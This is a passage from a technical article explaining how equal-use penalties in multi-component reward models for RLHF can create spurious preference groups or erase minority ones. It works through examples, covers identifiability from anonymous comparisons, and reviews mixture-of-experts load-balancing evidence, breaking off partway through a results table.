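# How equal-use penalties in reward learning can invent or erase minority preferences

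## Why reward models are split into components and pushed toward equal use

Developers train a reward model on human comparisons to score responses or behaviour, then use its scores to train another model, such as a chatbot or a robot controller. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to predict their picks. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

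Most reward models use one scoring function for everybody. Some have several components, also called heads or experts, each meant to capture one kind of preference. Training can end with one component handling all the data, so designers often add an equal-use penalty, meaning any loss term, prior or constraint that pushes the components toward equal shares of the data. But the groups of people behind the data are rarely equal in size, so the penalty can keep a component in use that corresponds to no distinct set of preferences, or leave a small group with no component that predicts its choices. Removing the penalty is not an obvious fix, because it can be the only thing keeping more than one component in use.

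### One score for everybody

The most common training objective for reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from 1952 for turning scores into choices. Write $r(x,a)$ for the reward of response $a$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

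Equal rewards give a 50 per cent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 per cent and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts $r$ to minimise the sum of $-\log P$ over the dataset, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators always choose $a$ over $b$ and the other 20 per cent always choose $b$. The best single fit is a reward difference of $\log 4$, about 1.39. The fit would be the same if every annotator preferred $a$ but chose $b$ by mistake one time in five. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes fitting one Bradley-Terry model as treating differences between users as noise around an agreed ranking.

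In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe how the averaging ranks a whole set of responses. In the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and a score that can be set independently for every response, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda score, the probability of beating a randomly drawn alternative. Suppose 70 per cent of people rank three responses $a, c, b$ and 30 per cent rank them $b, c, a$. Against a random rival, $a$ wins 70 per cent of the time, $c$ 50 per cent and $b$ 30 per cent. The fitted order is therefore $a, c, b$, which matches the majority's order and puts the minority's favourite last. In other populations, Halpern and colleagues point out, the same rule ranks compromise responses that no group strongly objects to higher and polarising ones lower.

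A single reward model fitted to several people's choices may match none of their preferences. In a toy example from *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023), one annotator likes iced coffee and another likes hot coffee, but the dataset does not record who made each choice, and the fitted model captures neither preference. When one group supplies most of the data, the model leans more towards that group. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalised reward models, starts from the premise that a model trained on everyone's data tends to learn the majority's preferences.

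Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), who introduce *MiCRo*, a reward model with several components, prove a lower bound on the loss of any single reward function, however flexible. They assume that the population consists of $K$ groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and that every group accounts for at least a share $\rho$ of the choices on every prompt. The loss is then at least the randomness in each group's own choices plus $2\rho K$ times the variance, across groups, of the groups' choice probabilities. This second term grows as the groups disagree more, and collecting more data does not remove it.

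In their bound, Shen and colleagues average each group's choice probability over pairs of responses before taking the variance. If both responses are drawn independently from the same language model, in no particular order, that average is one half for every group, so the variance is zero. The same proof also works for each pair separately, and the variance is then nonzero when the groups' choice probabilities differ. For two groups whose probabilities on a pair differ by $d$, with the smaller group holding a share $m$, the bound's second term is $m d^2$.

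Suppose the majority chooses $a$ with probability 0.9 and the minority with probability 0.1. If the groups are of equal size, the bound guarantees an excess loss of at least 0.32 nats per comparison (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If the minority is 5 per cent, it guarantees only 0.032. The exact excesses are 0.37 and 0.08. Excluding a smaller group raises the average loss less, which is a reason not to rely on average loss to detect exclusion.

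The benchmark here is also demanding, because it is a predictor that is given the group each choice came from. On a single pair of responses, splitting the model into components recovers none of the excess unless the input or the person's other choices indicate the person's group.

### A mixture of reward functions

The alternative is a model with $K$ reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and a router, the part that decides how much weight each component gets. Let $\pi_k(x)$ be the weight on component $k$ for prompt $x$; the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The probability of a choice is now a weighted average of $K$ Bradley-Terry probabilities, and training maximises the log-likelihood

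$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x_i)\,\sigma\big(r_k(x_i,a_i) - r_k(x_i,b_i)\big),$$

where $a_i$ is the response that the annotator chose in comparison $i$ and $b_i$ is the one they rejected. In the simplest version the weights do not depend on the prompt at all and are just $K$ fixed shares.

A multi-component reward model can also average the rewards first and apply the Bradley-Terry rule once, to the average, as *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does for robots. When the weights depend only on the input, the weighted average is still one function of the input, so opposed preferences about the same pair cancel. The mixture likelihood can hold them in separate components. It also gives each component its own training signal, whereas averaging first sends every active component the same one. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) gives this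 difference as the reason for preferring the mixture form.

The data do not record which component should account for which choice. Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard way to fit a mixture under those conditions. It alternates between guessing the assignments and refitting the components:

1. Start with $K$ different reward functions and a share for each.
2. For every comparison, compute each component's responsibility: its share times the probability it gave to the observed choice, divided by the sum of that product over all components.
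3. Refit each reward function on all the comparisons, weighting each comparison by the component's responsibility for it.
4. Set each component's share to its average responsibility, and go back to step 2.

If two components have equal shares and give an observed choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, their responsibilities are two thirds and one third, which is weak evidence for the first component. But if the dataset records who made each choice, step 2 can multiply the probabilities across all of one person's choices. After five choices like this one, the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of the first component, or 97 per cent. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes recent methods of this kind that infer hidden user types and train a separate policy for each.

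Neural reward models usually take gradient steps on the likelihood instead of refitting in full. This is the same loop in smaller increments, because a gradient step on the objective of step 3 is also a gradient step on the likelihood. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (Candocia, Varma and Davenport, 2026) uses this identity to analyze mixtures of linear regression models.

### How one component takes everything

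The procedure's weakness is that a small early lead by one component can grow, because the router determines which data each component learns from, and the components' errors then determine the routing.

Suppose two components start with equal shares, and on every comparison the first gives the observed choice a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.5. One pass of EM raises the first component's share to 0.545. Each pass multiplies the ratio of the first share to the second by 1.2, so even with both reward functions frozen, the first component's share reaches 86 per cent after ten passes and 97 per cent after twenty. In real training, the first component also improves faster, because the gradient a component receives from a comparison is proportional to its responsibility for that comparison. The second component receives weak gradients, so it keeps predicting poorly and loses still more responsibility.

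Collapse is the end state, in which one or a few components do all the work. Some models describe each user by a learned variable instead of keeping a list of components, and there the matching failure is that the model ignores the variable. (Shares that shrink to zero are not always a fault. A population with one set of preferences needs only one component.)

Much of the experience with collapse comes from mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. An expert gets no gradient from tokens sent only to other experts, and Li (2026) notes in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* that unpopular experts may go untrained for long stretches. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes rarely used experts the same way.

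There is less evidence from reward models, and it is mixed. When Yuan and colleagues removed the balancing term from their robotics model, routing collapsed to a single expert within 1,000 training epochs. Wang and colleagues trained a mixture reward model for text with no balancing term and found nearly uniform routing, at 99.6 per cent of the maximum entropy. Routing in reward models can therefore collapse without a balancing term, but does not always, so whether a given model needs protection against collapse needs to be measured.

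### Four ways to push toward equal use

The per-input entropy penalty acts on every routing decision:

$$L_{\text{input}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x_i)\log \pi_k(x_i).$$

The inner sum is the negative entropy of the router's weights on one input. It is lowest, at $-\log K$, when every weight is $1/K$, and highest, at 0, when one component has all the weight. Shen and colleagues add this term to their loss with a coefficient of 0.5. The term does not penalize the reward functions, but it lets the router depart from uniform weights on a prompt only as far as the gain in likelihood outweighs the added penalty.

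It also gives specialisation and collapse the same score. With two equally common kinds of prompt and two components, a router that sends each kind to its own component scores 0, and so does a router that sends everything to the first component.

An average-use penalty separates those cases, because it acts only on shares averaged over a batch $B$ of training examples. Yuan and colleagues use the squared distance from equal shares:

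$$L_{\text{avg}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\bar\pi_k - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2, \qquad \bar\pi_k = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\pi_k(x).$$

The specialised router now scores 0 and the collapsed one 0.5. Language models more often use a product form,

$$L_{\text{prod}} = K\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_k P_k,$$

where $f_k$ is the fraction of tokens that the router actually sends to expert $k$ and $P_k$ is the average probability it gives that expert. If the two coincide, Candocia and colleagues observe, the product form equals $K$ divided by the effective number of components, which is one over the sum of squared shares. Take four components with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared shares sum to 0.52, the effective number is 1.9, and the product form gives 2.08 against a minimum of 1.

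In this idealised case, the two formulas differ only by a scale factor and a constant, because expanding the square in $L_{\text{avg}}$ gives the sum of squared shares minus $1/K$.

An average-use penalty allows each input to be routed as decisively as the data warrant. Wang and colleagues use a third variant of this penalty, which maximises the entropy of the batch-average weights. They also minimise the entropy on each input, which is the reverse of the per-input penalty above. But an average-use penalty still constrains each component's total use across the batch, so it counts against a component for a group that makes up a twentieth of the batch, however well that component predicts. If the batch shrinks to a single example, an average-use penalty becomes a per-input one.

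Balancing the experts in a language model also makes it faster, because they sit on different processors and, as Li explains, the whole system waits for the busiest one. A reward model whose components are a few linear functions on top of one shared network has no such bottleneck, so the only reason to balance it is to help learning.

The equal-size constraint replaces the penalty with a hard rule: every component must receive exactly $1/K$ of the data. *BalLOT* (2025) treats the version for k-means clustering, which groups points around $k$ centres, as a transport problem. Let $c_{ik}$ be the cost of assigning item $i$ to component $k$. The assignment step solves

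$$\min_{F \ge 0}\ \sum_{i,k} F_{ik}\,c_{ik} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k F_{ik} = \frac{1}{N}, \qquad \sum_i F_{ik} = \frac{1}{K}.$$

Clustering minimizes squared distance, whereas a reward model would minimize the negative log-probability that component $k$ gives to the observed choice. The component sizes are fixed however much evidence there is, and there is no coefficient to lower that would relax them. Only which items go in each component can vary.

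A Dirichlet prior on shares, the fourth form, comes from Bayesian statistics. It adds $-(\alpha-1)\sum_k \log \pi_k$ to the total negative log-likelihood, where the $\pi_k$ are fixed shares and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The share update in step 4 of EM becomes

$$\pi_k = \frac{N_k + \alpha - 1}{N + K(\alpha - 1)},$$

with $N_k$ the sum of component $k$'s responsibilities. For $\alpha$ above 1 the effect is that of $\alpha - 1$ imaginary comparisons in every component, and $\alpha = 1$ switches the prior off. With 10,000 comparisons, four components and $\alpha = 11$, a component responsible for 500 comparisons gets a share of 5.08 per cent instead of 5. The prior leaves both individual assignments and group sizes free once the data are plentiful. The entropy, squared-distance and product penalties do not fade like this, since designers usually add them with a fixed coefficient to a loss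 averaged over examples, and there they weigh as much at a million comparisons as at a thousand.

### Sets of people and kinds of input

A component can represent a group of people or a kind of input, and papers often switch between these meanings. If one person wants terse answers about code and long ones about history, a router that receives only the prompt can handle the difference. But if two people disagree about how long an answer on history should be, that router gives both people the same weights because the prompt is the same.

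Shen and colleagues describe their components as subpopulations of annotators, but in the first stage of training the weights depend only on the prompt. Yuan and colleagues cite conflicts between annotators as the motivation for their model, which routes by trajectory, the record of the robot's behaviour. MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier system that addresses minority preferences, uses weights that do not depend on the input.

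Routing by person also needs data that many preference datasets lack. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) analyses anonymous forced choices on a single question. An even split between two answers could come from undecided people who each choose at random, two firm camps of equal size, or people who would rather have abstained, and no test on the anonymous choices can tell these apart.

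Asking the same person twice separates the first two cases. In the coin-tossing population, two answers from one person disagree half the time, as often as answers from two different people. In the population of two camps, one person's answers never disagree. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two disagreement rates is exactly half the lasting variance between people. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly concludes that methods that minimise an average loss, which covers most of practical machine learning, cannot consistently estimate from anonymous data how much rewards vary across users, but that pairs of choices by the same person avoid this problem.

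When the data cannot distinguish two camps from one undecided population, the likelihood may do little to counteract a penalty that favours two equally used components. The meaning of equal use also depends on whether the model routes by input or by person. With routing by input, equal use means that each component handles the same number of prompts. With routing by person, it could mean equal numbers of users or equal numbers of comparisons, and a small group of prolific annotators makes up a larger share of the comparisons than of the users.

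Under any of these readings, the target is $1/K$, and the designer picks $K$ before training. There is no reason to expect a population's preferences to fall into $K$ equal groups. If the true groups happen to be equal, the penalty and the data push the model toward the same split. What happens when they are unequal?

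## A worked example: a ten per cent minority under each kind of penalty

In this example, two groups of users choose between two responses, option 1 and option 2. Ninety per cent of users choose option 1 with probability 0.9. The other 10 per cent choose it with probability 0.1, so they favour option 2 as strongly as the majority favours option 1. Overall, option 1 wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of comparisons. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured on a trained model.

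A model given every user's group would still have a loss of 0.325 nats per comparison, because the users' choices are partly random. A single reward function for everybody predicts 0.82 and has a loss of 0.471, so splitting the model can reduce the loss by at most 0.146 nats. The separated solution achieves this full reduction, with component A predicting 0.9 for the majority and component B predicting 0.1 for the minority. Their shares are then 90 and 10 per cent, so the effective number of components is only 1.22.

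For the equal-size constraint and the average-use penalty, this example assumes that each user has made enough recorded choices to reveal their group, and that the router sends each user to one component. These are good conditions for finding the minority.

### An equal-size constraint

With two components, A and B, each must receive half the users. The best arrangement fills A with majority users. B gets the remaining majority users, who are 40 per cent of the population, and the whole minority, who are 10 per cent. Majority users therefore make up 80 per cent of B, and its best prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

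Under the constraint, neither component favours option 2, so the minority who prefer it are no longer represented. Someone who took each component to represent a group of users would conclude that half the population strongly prefers option 1 and the other half moderately prefers it, although no user in this population has moderate preferences.

A developer watching only the average loss would see an improvement and miss the problem. The average falls by 0.022 nats compared with a single reward function, about 15 per cent of the possible reduction. The loss on minority users also falls, from 1.56 to 1.24, but this is still worse than the 0.69 that would result from giving both options equal probability.

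The dilution follows a simple rule. A component holds $1/K$ of the users, so a minority with share $p$ can make up at most

$$\frac{p}{1/K} = pK$$

of it, up to a ceiling of 1. For the 10 per cent minority:

| Components $K$ | Largest minority part of one component | That component's prediction for option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.74 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.58 |
| 5 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.26 |
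| 10 | 100% | 0.10 |

In this example, a component can favour the minority's option only if $pK$, the minority's share of the population times the number of components, exceeds one half. The minority must therefore be larger than 25 per cent of the population with two components, or 12.5 per cent with four.

At $K = 10$ the minority fits one component exactly, and the majority is spread over nine copies of the same reward function, eight of them surplus. The copies would probably not stay identical in a real training run, because a router that assigns users by fit would group majority users who happened to pick option 2 unusually often, and their component would learn that chance pattern. With eleven components, the minority fills one and part of another, where it makes up 10 per cent of the users.

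Designers of language models have used hard constraints of this kind. *BASE Layers* (2021) describes a layer that scores every token against every expert, then computes the equal-size assignment with the highest total score. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that adding a bias to each expert's scores can produce the same assignment. The right biases lower the scores of popular experts and raise those of the others, so that each token in the best balanced assignment is at one of its highest-scoring experts after the biases are added.

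In the example, once A predicts 0.9 and B predicts 0.74, the price is 0.081 nats, the fit a majority user loses by going to B. At that price every majority user is indifferent between the two components, so the price does not determine which of them go to B. As *Exact Quantile Balancing* also notes, an arbitrary tie-breaking rule need not give a balanced result.

Making the components equal in size would increase the loss much more if we started from the separated solution. Sending a majority user to a component that predicts 0.1 adds 0.8 × log 9 = 1.76 nats. A hard constraint forces equal sizes however much this increases the loss. An average-use penalty can add only a limited amount to the loss, and the designer sets that limit through the penalty's strength.

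### An average-use penalty

Take the squared-distance penalty with strength $L$. Let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two components' shares, and move a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the users from A to B. The penalty changes by about $-2L\varepsilon(s_A - s_B)$. If the move costs $c$ nats of fit per user, it lowers the total when

$$c < 2L\,(s_A - s_B).$$

The same rule holds for any number of components, with A and B standing for the pair that the user moves between.

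The gap in shares is 0.8 in the separated solution. At $L = 1$ the right-hand side is 1.6, just below the loss of 1.76 nats from moving a majority user, so the users stay where they are and the solution is stable, but its penalty is 2 × 0.4² = 0.32.

The diluted solution, with four majority users in B for every minority user, has no penalty and an excess loss of 0.12. It is also stable after a small adjustment, in which a few majority users move back to A and the shares settle at 52 per cent in A and 48 per cent in B. The total remains about 0.12. At this penalty strength, the objective ranks the solution without a minority component well ahead of the one that represents everybody correctly.

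At $L = 0.3$ the order reverses. The separated solution's penalty drops to 0.096, while the diluted one settles at shares of about 60 and 40 per cent with a total of 0.12. The full range looks like this:

| Strength $L$ | Stable solutions | Lower total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.23 | Separated | Separated |
| 0.23 to 0.38 | Both | Separated |
| 0.38 to 1.10 | Both | Diluted |
| Above 1.10 | Diluted | Diluted |

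When both solutions are stable, the one that training reaches depends on where it starts and how users move. The separated solution at $L = 1$ is barely stable. If about 3 users in every 1,000 cross from A to B and B refits to include them, B's prediction rises enough to make the next crossing worthwhile, and users keep crossing until the shares are nearly equal. Noise in a training run could easily move that many users. At $L = 0.3$, about 10 per cent of all users would have to cross to start the same process.

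These figures understate the risk early in training because they assume that B has already learned the minority's preferences. Suppose A already predicts 0.9 but B still predicts 0.5. Moving a majority user to B then increases the prediction loss by only 0.37 nats. With a gap of 0.8 in the shares and a penalty of strength 0.3, the move reduces the penalty by 0.48, so majority users move to B before it can specialise. The penalty can therefore prevent training from reaching a solution that it would leave unchanged once reached.

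Smaller minorities are easier to erase. For a group of 5 per cent, the diluted solution becomes the best-scoring solution at about $L = 0.18$ instead of 0.38, because absorbing fewer people reduces the fit less and the penalty is larger for a smaller component.

Extra components work in the other direction. With four, the model can divide the majority equally among three copies at no cost in fit, giving shares of 30, 30, 30 and 10 per cent. The remaining penalty is only $0.03L$, and the diluted solution does not take the lead until $L$ reaches about 2.8. An average-use penalty with components to spare thus tends to cut up the majority before it touches the minority. The minority survives, but a count of the components in use would suggest four kinds of preference where there are two. (Under the equal-size constraint, by contrast, four components still leave the minority outnumbered in its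 own component.)

The product penalty common in language models gives a similar threshold. *ST-MoE* (2022) points out that gradients pass through the router's average probabilities but not through the fractions of tokens it sends to each expert. The push from one expert toward another is therefore the coefficient times $K$ times the gap between those fractions. With two experts, a squared penalty with $L$ equal to this coefficient gives the same push.

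Yuan and colleagues use a squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, far below every threshold in the table. But the thresholds do not apply directly to their model, because it averages rewards before predicting a choice and routes by trajectory.

### A per-input entropy penalty

Suppose that the router's only input is the prompt, as in the one Shen and colleagues train first, so it gives everyone the same weights on this pair. Let $w$ be the weight on B, and hold the components fixed at 0.9 and 0.1. The model then predicts option 1 with probability $P = 0.9 - 0.8w$. Without a penalty, the best weight is $w = 0.1$, which equals the true size of the minority and makes $P$ match the observed 82 per cent.

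With an entropy penalty of strength 0.5, the value Shen and colleagues use, the best weight solves

$$0.8\left(\frac{0.82}{P} - \frac{0.18}{1-P}\right) = 0.5\,\log\frac{1-w}{w}.$$

The left side is the fit lost by shifting a little more weight to B, and the right side is the reduction in the penalty. They are equal at $w \approx 0.27$. This gives the minority nearly three times its true weight, and the model predicts that option 1 wins 68 or 69 per cent of the time when it actually wins 82 per cent. The prediction loss rises by 0.047 nats, but the penalty term falls by 0.128. Even at a penalty strength of 0.1, the minority's weight would be 15 per cent.

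So far the penalty has exaggerated the minority instead of erasing it, but that result depends on the components staying fixed, and they change during training. The penalty is lowest when $w$ is one half, and the model then fits the pooled choices perfectly as long as its two predictions average 0.82. The predictions could be 0.9 and 0.74, 0.82 and 0.82, or 1 and 0.64. No other solution can score better than these on either part of the objective.

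None of the optimal solutions represents the minority. A cannot predict more than 1, so B cannot predict less than 0.64, and both components favour option 1. For this single pair, a per-input penalty of any strength above zero has this result once the components can adjust freely.

A trained reward model has less freedom because it must fit thousands of prompts with shared parameters, so changing B's prediction for one pair also changes it for others. Shen and colleagues restrict the model further by training only small linear components on top of a frozen network. Their components may therefore settle somewhere between the fixed case, where the minority's weight is inflated, and the free case, where its preferences disappear, but we can't determine where from this calculation.

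### What pooled choices can reveal

The pooled data do not counteract the penalty here, because a population in which every user chooses option 1 with probability 0.82 would produce the same dataset, up to sampling noise. A single reward function would be correct for that population, and two components predicting 0.9 and 0.1 would both describe groups that do not exist.

A rate of 82 per cent is ambiguous in the same way as the even split that Saravanan and colleagues examined. It could mean that 82 per cent of people always choose option 1 and 18 per cent never do. It could also mean that 64 per cent always choose it and the other 36 per cent have no preference, but pick at random because they have to answer. In the second case, 18 per cent of the answers favour option 2, but there is no dissenting group to represent. Asking more users would not distinguish the two cases, because both produce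 the same rate.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that anonymous comparisons cannot even reveal which of two responses has the higher average reward across users. Suppose 90 per cent of users choose option 1 with probability 0.911, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.3 in its favour. The other 10 per cent have a difference of 30 in favour of option 2, so they practically never choose option 1. The pooled rate for option 1 is still 82 per cent, but the average reward now favours option 2. The choices alone cannot show whether such strong preferences exist, and whether their strength should count in this way is a separate question.

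The argument is strongest for a single pair, or for reward functions free to take any value on each pair. Structure across pairs can supply the missing information. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies two groups that each follow a Bradley-Terry model over the same items. With at least five items, the pooled win rates determine both groups' rewards and their shares, except in a set of cases with measure zero. The threshold of five is plausible because five items give ten win rates for nine unknowns (four relative rewards per group and one share), whereas four items give six win rates for seven unknowns.

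This theorem concerns exact win rates, and Zhang and colleagues do not consider how much data or computation an estimate would take. It also requires repeated comparisons between the same items, while a chatbot dataset may contain thousands of prompts with one comparison each. A reward model can connect those prompts only through its shared parameters, and that connection weakens as the model becomes more flexible.

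*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) considers a natural example of the exceptional cases, a population split evenly between two exactly opposite reward functions. Each option in every pair is then chosen 50 per cent of the time, as it would be if nobody had a preference.

Chidambaram and colleagues' remedy is to offer three options. Suppose half the population gives options $a$, $b$ and $c$ rewards of 2.2, 0 and −2.2, and the other half gives the reverse. People asked for their favourite of the three pick $b$ only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if everyone were indifferent. Drawing on an earlier econometrics result, they show that one such choice per person identifies the whole distribution of preferences, provided rewards are linear and the options vary enough. *When it comes to predicting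 people's preferences*, from MIT News, describes a related proof that rankings of three alternatives carry information about correlations in preferences, while two-way comparisons alone carry none.

Asking each person the same question twice also helps. The two answers differ 18 per cent of the time in the example and 29.5 per cent of the time in the uniform population.

Two answers per person reveal lasting disagreement but may not reveal the size of the minority. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows that $t$ yes-or-no answers per person carry no information beyond the first $t$ moments of the population (the average probability of a yes, the average of its square, and so on). Suppose that 80 per cent of users choose option 1 with probability 0.94 and 20 per cent with probability 0.34. The average probability is 0.82 and the average square is 0.73, both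 the same as in the original example, so two answers per person cannot distinguish this 20 per cent minority from the original 10 per cent one. A third answer could, but only just, because all three answers would be option 1 for 65.6 per cent of people in the original population and 67.2 per cent in the alternative.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, reach the more hopeful result that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of preferences, though one comparison per person does not identify even its spread. They assume that each person's reward is a linear function of the response's features and that the researcher can choose comparisons in every direction of the feature space, so varied pairs provide information that repeating one question cannot. But they also observe that preference datasets typically drop the annotators'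 identifiers, so a person's second answer cannot be linked to the first and is of no use.

An entropy penalty also has less effect when each person's answers are linked. Suppose the model multiplies the probabilities of all of one person's choices before averaging over components, as the algorithm by Chidambaram and colleagues does. Forcing equal router weights then amounts to a wrong first guess about the person's group, which adds at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the loss once per person. Keeping the components separate lowers the loss by 0.146 nats per choice. With five or more choices per person, separate components for the majority and the minority therefore give a lower loss than a single reward function, even if the penalty holds the router's weights at one half.

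## Mixtures of experts: collapse, load balancing and recovery of the true groups

A calculation can show which solution an objective favours, but not whether training will reach it. The closest experiments on that question come from mixtures of experts, whose designers usually balance the load across experts. These models predict words, image labels or synthetic numbers rather than learning from human preferences. But their balancing penalties use the same formulas as those in reward models, and in some experiments the researchers knew the true groups.

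### Why designers balance the load

Without balancing, routers often send most tokens to a few experts. *Input Domain Aware MoE* (Hua, Cao and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the gradient that trains the router. An expert's routing score for a kind of token rises when the expert lowers the loss more than the other selected experts do, and it rises faster if the router already gives that expert a high probability. A slight early lead therefore grows, as it can between the components of a reward model, and the router eventually stops choosing some of the other experts.

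Such "dead" experts waste capacity. The larger model in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* stores 10.3 billion parameters but uses only about 1.7 billion on any one token. Developers store the rest so that different tokens can use different experts. If the router always picks the same experts, the model is effectively much smaller.

Uneven loads cause other hardware problems besides the wait for the busiest processor. Li describes systems in which each expert can accept only a fixed number of tokens per batch. When a popular expert overflows, the system may drop the excess tokens. Uneven loads also create bottlenecks in communication between processors. Engineers can relieve some of these problems without changing the router, for example by copying a busy expert onto several processors, which then share the work evenly while the experts' shares stay unequal. Hardware limits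 are therefore a reason to balance the load across processors, but they require equal use of the experts only when the experts cannot be copied or moved.

### What surplus components do

Starved experts are a problem if there are real groups for them to learn. But a model can also have more components than the population has groups, which statisticians call an overfitted mixture. Suppose everyone has the same preferences and the model has two components. The model can fit the population perfectly either by giving one component all the weight, or by learning the same reward function in both and dividing the weight between them in any proportion. Both fits make identical predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. The second is the simplest case of an invented group, because the model gives weight to an extra component that doesn't represent distinct preferences.

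Judith Rousseau and Kerrie Mengersen proved in 2011 that a Dirichlet prior on the shares decides between the two. van Havre, White and colleagues (2015), in *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components*, restate the theorem in terms of the prior's strength $\alpha$ and the number of parameters $d$ in each component:

- If $\alpha < d/2$, the surplus components empty out as the number of observations $n$ grows, and their weights shrink at the rate $n^{-1/2}$.
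- If $\alpha > d/2$, two or more components tend to become duplicates, and each keeps a weight that does not shrink to zero.

A rough calculation shows where $d/2$ comes from. With $n$ observations, we can't detect errors in the fitted distribution smaller than about $n^{-1/2}$. A surplus component can therefore have any weight below about $n^{-1/2}$, and a Dirichlet prior gives that range a probability of about $(n^{-1/2})^{\alpha} = n^{-\alpha/2}$.

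Duplicates are less tightly constrained, because if two components sit on opposite sides of the true parameters, the main part of their errors cancels and the remaining error is roughly the square of the distance between them. They can then be as far apart as $n^{-1/4}$ in each of $d$ directions, a region with prior probability of about $n^{-d/4}$. The posterior distribution concentrates on whichever region has the higher prior probability. The region with an almost empty component has the higher prior probability when $\alpha/2 < d/4$, or $\alpha < d/2$.

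The theorem shows how a prior can have almost no effect on real groups but a permanent effect on surplus components. The earlier prior with $\alpha = 11$ barely changed a real group's share. But if each component has fewer than 22 parameters, 11 is above $d/2$, and the same prior keeps duplicates in use however large the dataset becomes. This is because a wrong share for a real group makes the model fit the data worse, while the fit is the same however duplicates divide a share between them.

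The threshold of $d/2$ applies to a full Bayesian analysis, which averages over all plausible parameter values. Developers usually train a neural reward model to a single set of parameters, which lowers the threshold to 1 regardless of component size. Duplicate components fit the data as well as a single component does, so the prior's penalty alone determines which solution training favors. For any $\alpha$ above 1, this penalty is lower when duplicates split a group's weight than when one component is nearly empty. Average-use penalties have the same effect, even with a tiny coefficient, because the two solutions fit equally well.

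A weak prior, by contrast, does not empty a real minority's component once there is enough data, because doing so would make the fit worse. With little data, the fit may worsen too little to prevent this.

Surplus components also empty slowly. One whose weight is exactly $n^{-1/2}$ still holds 100 of 10,000 comparisons. In *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022) prove that for several common priors the estimated number of occupied components does not converge to the true number, even when the surplus weights go to zero. They also extend a post-processing procedure that recovers the true number from the fitted mixture. The number of components in use is therefore a poor estimate of the number of groups even without an equal-use penalty.

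These results assume that each group's data follow the component's formula exactly. Alamichel and colleagues report that when they do not, the estimated number of components in a related class of models grows without limit as data accumulate. The Bradley-Terry model only approximates how people choose, so a mixture fitted to a large preference dataset could similarly add components that correct the formula's errors instead of representing more groups.

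A strong push toward equal use can still help during the search for a solution. With a very weak prior, the posterior has isolated peaks, and a sampler can get stuck on one of them. van Havre and colleagues therefore run up to 30 samplers side by side, with $\alpha$ ranging from 30 to almost zero, and let neighbouring samplers exchange solutions. The samplers with strong priors keep every component in use, so they explore widely. The final answer comes only from the sampler with the weakest prior, which empties the components that the data do not support. The equivalent for a reward model would be to penalise unequal use early in training and then reduce the penalty to zero.

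### Six groups and sixteen experts

Candocia and colleagues tested an average-use penalty on synthetic data with six known groups. Each group had its own cluster of inputs in ten dimensions and its own noisy linear rule for turning inputs into outputs. The clusters had a spread of 1 in each direction and their centres were at least 8 apart, so an input almost always revealed its group. The researchers fitted 16 linear experts to 10,000 examples and repeated each setting 20 times.

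The experts' shares were free to change. To the training loss, Candocia and colleagues added the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{k=1}^{16} \bar\pi_k \log (16\,\bar\pi_k),$$

where $\bar\pi_k$ is expert $k$'s average share of the routing over the whole training set. The sum is zero when every share is 1/16, and they varied the strength $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. A run succeeded if the fitted distribution stayed within 0.02 nats of the true one on new data at the last three checkpoints.

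In one version of the data, the six groups were equal in size. In the other, five groups had shares of about 39, 26, 17, 11 and 7 per cent, and the sixth had one in a million. The true effective number of groups is therefore 6 in the equal version and 3.79 in the skewed one.

| Strength $\lambda$ | Effective experts, equal groups | Effective experts, skewed groups | Success, equal groups | Success, skewed groups |
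|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.09 | 3.82 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | about 7.0 | about 5.4 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 or more | higher | higher | 0.25 to 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.45 |

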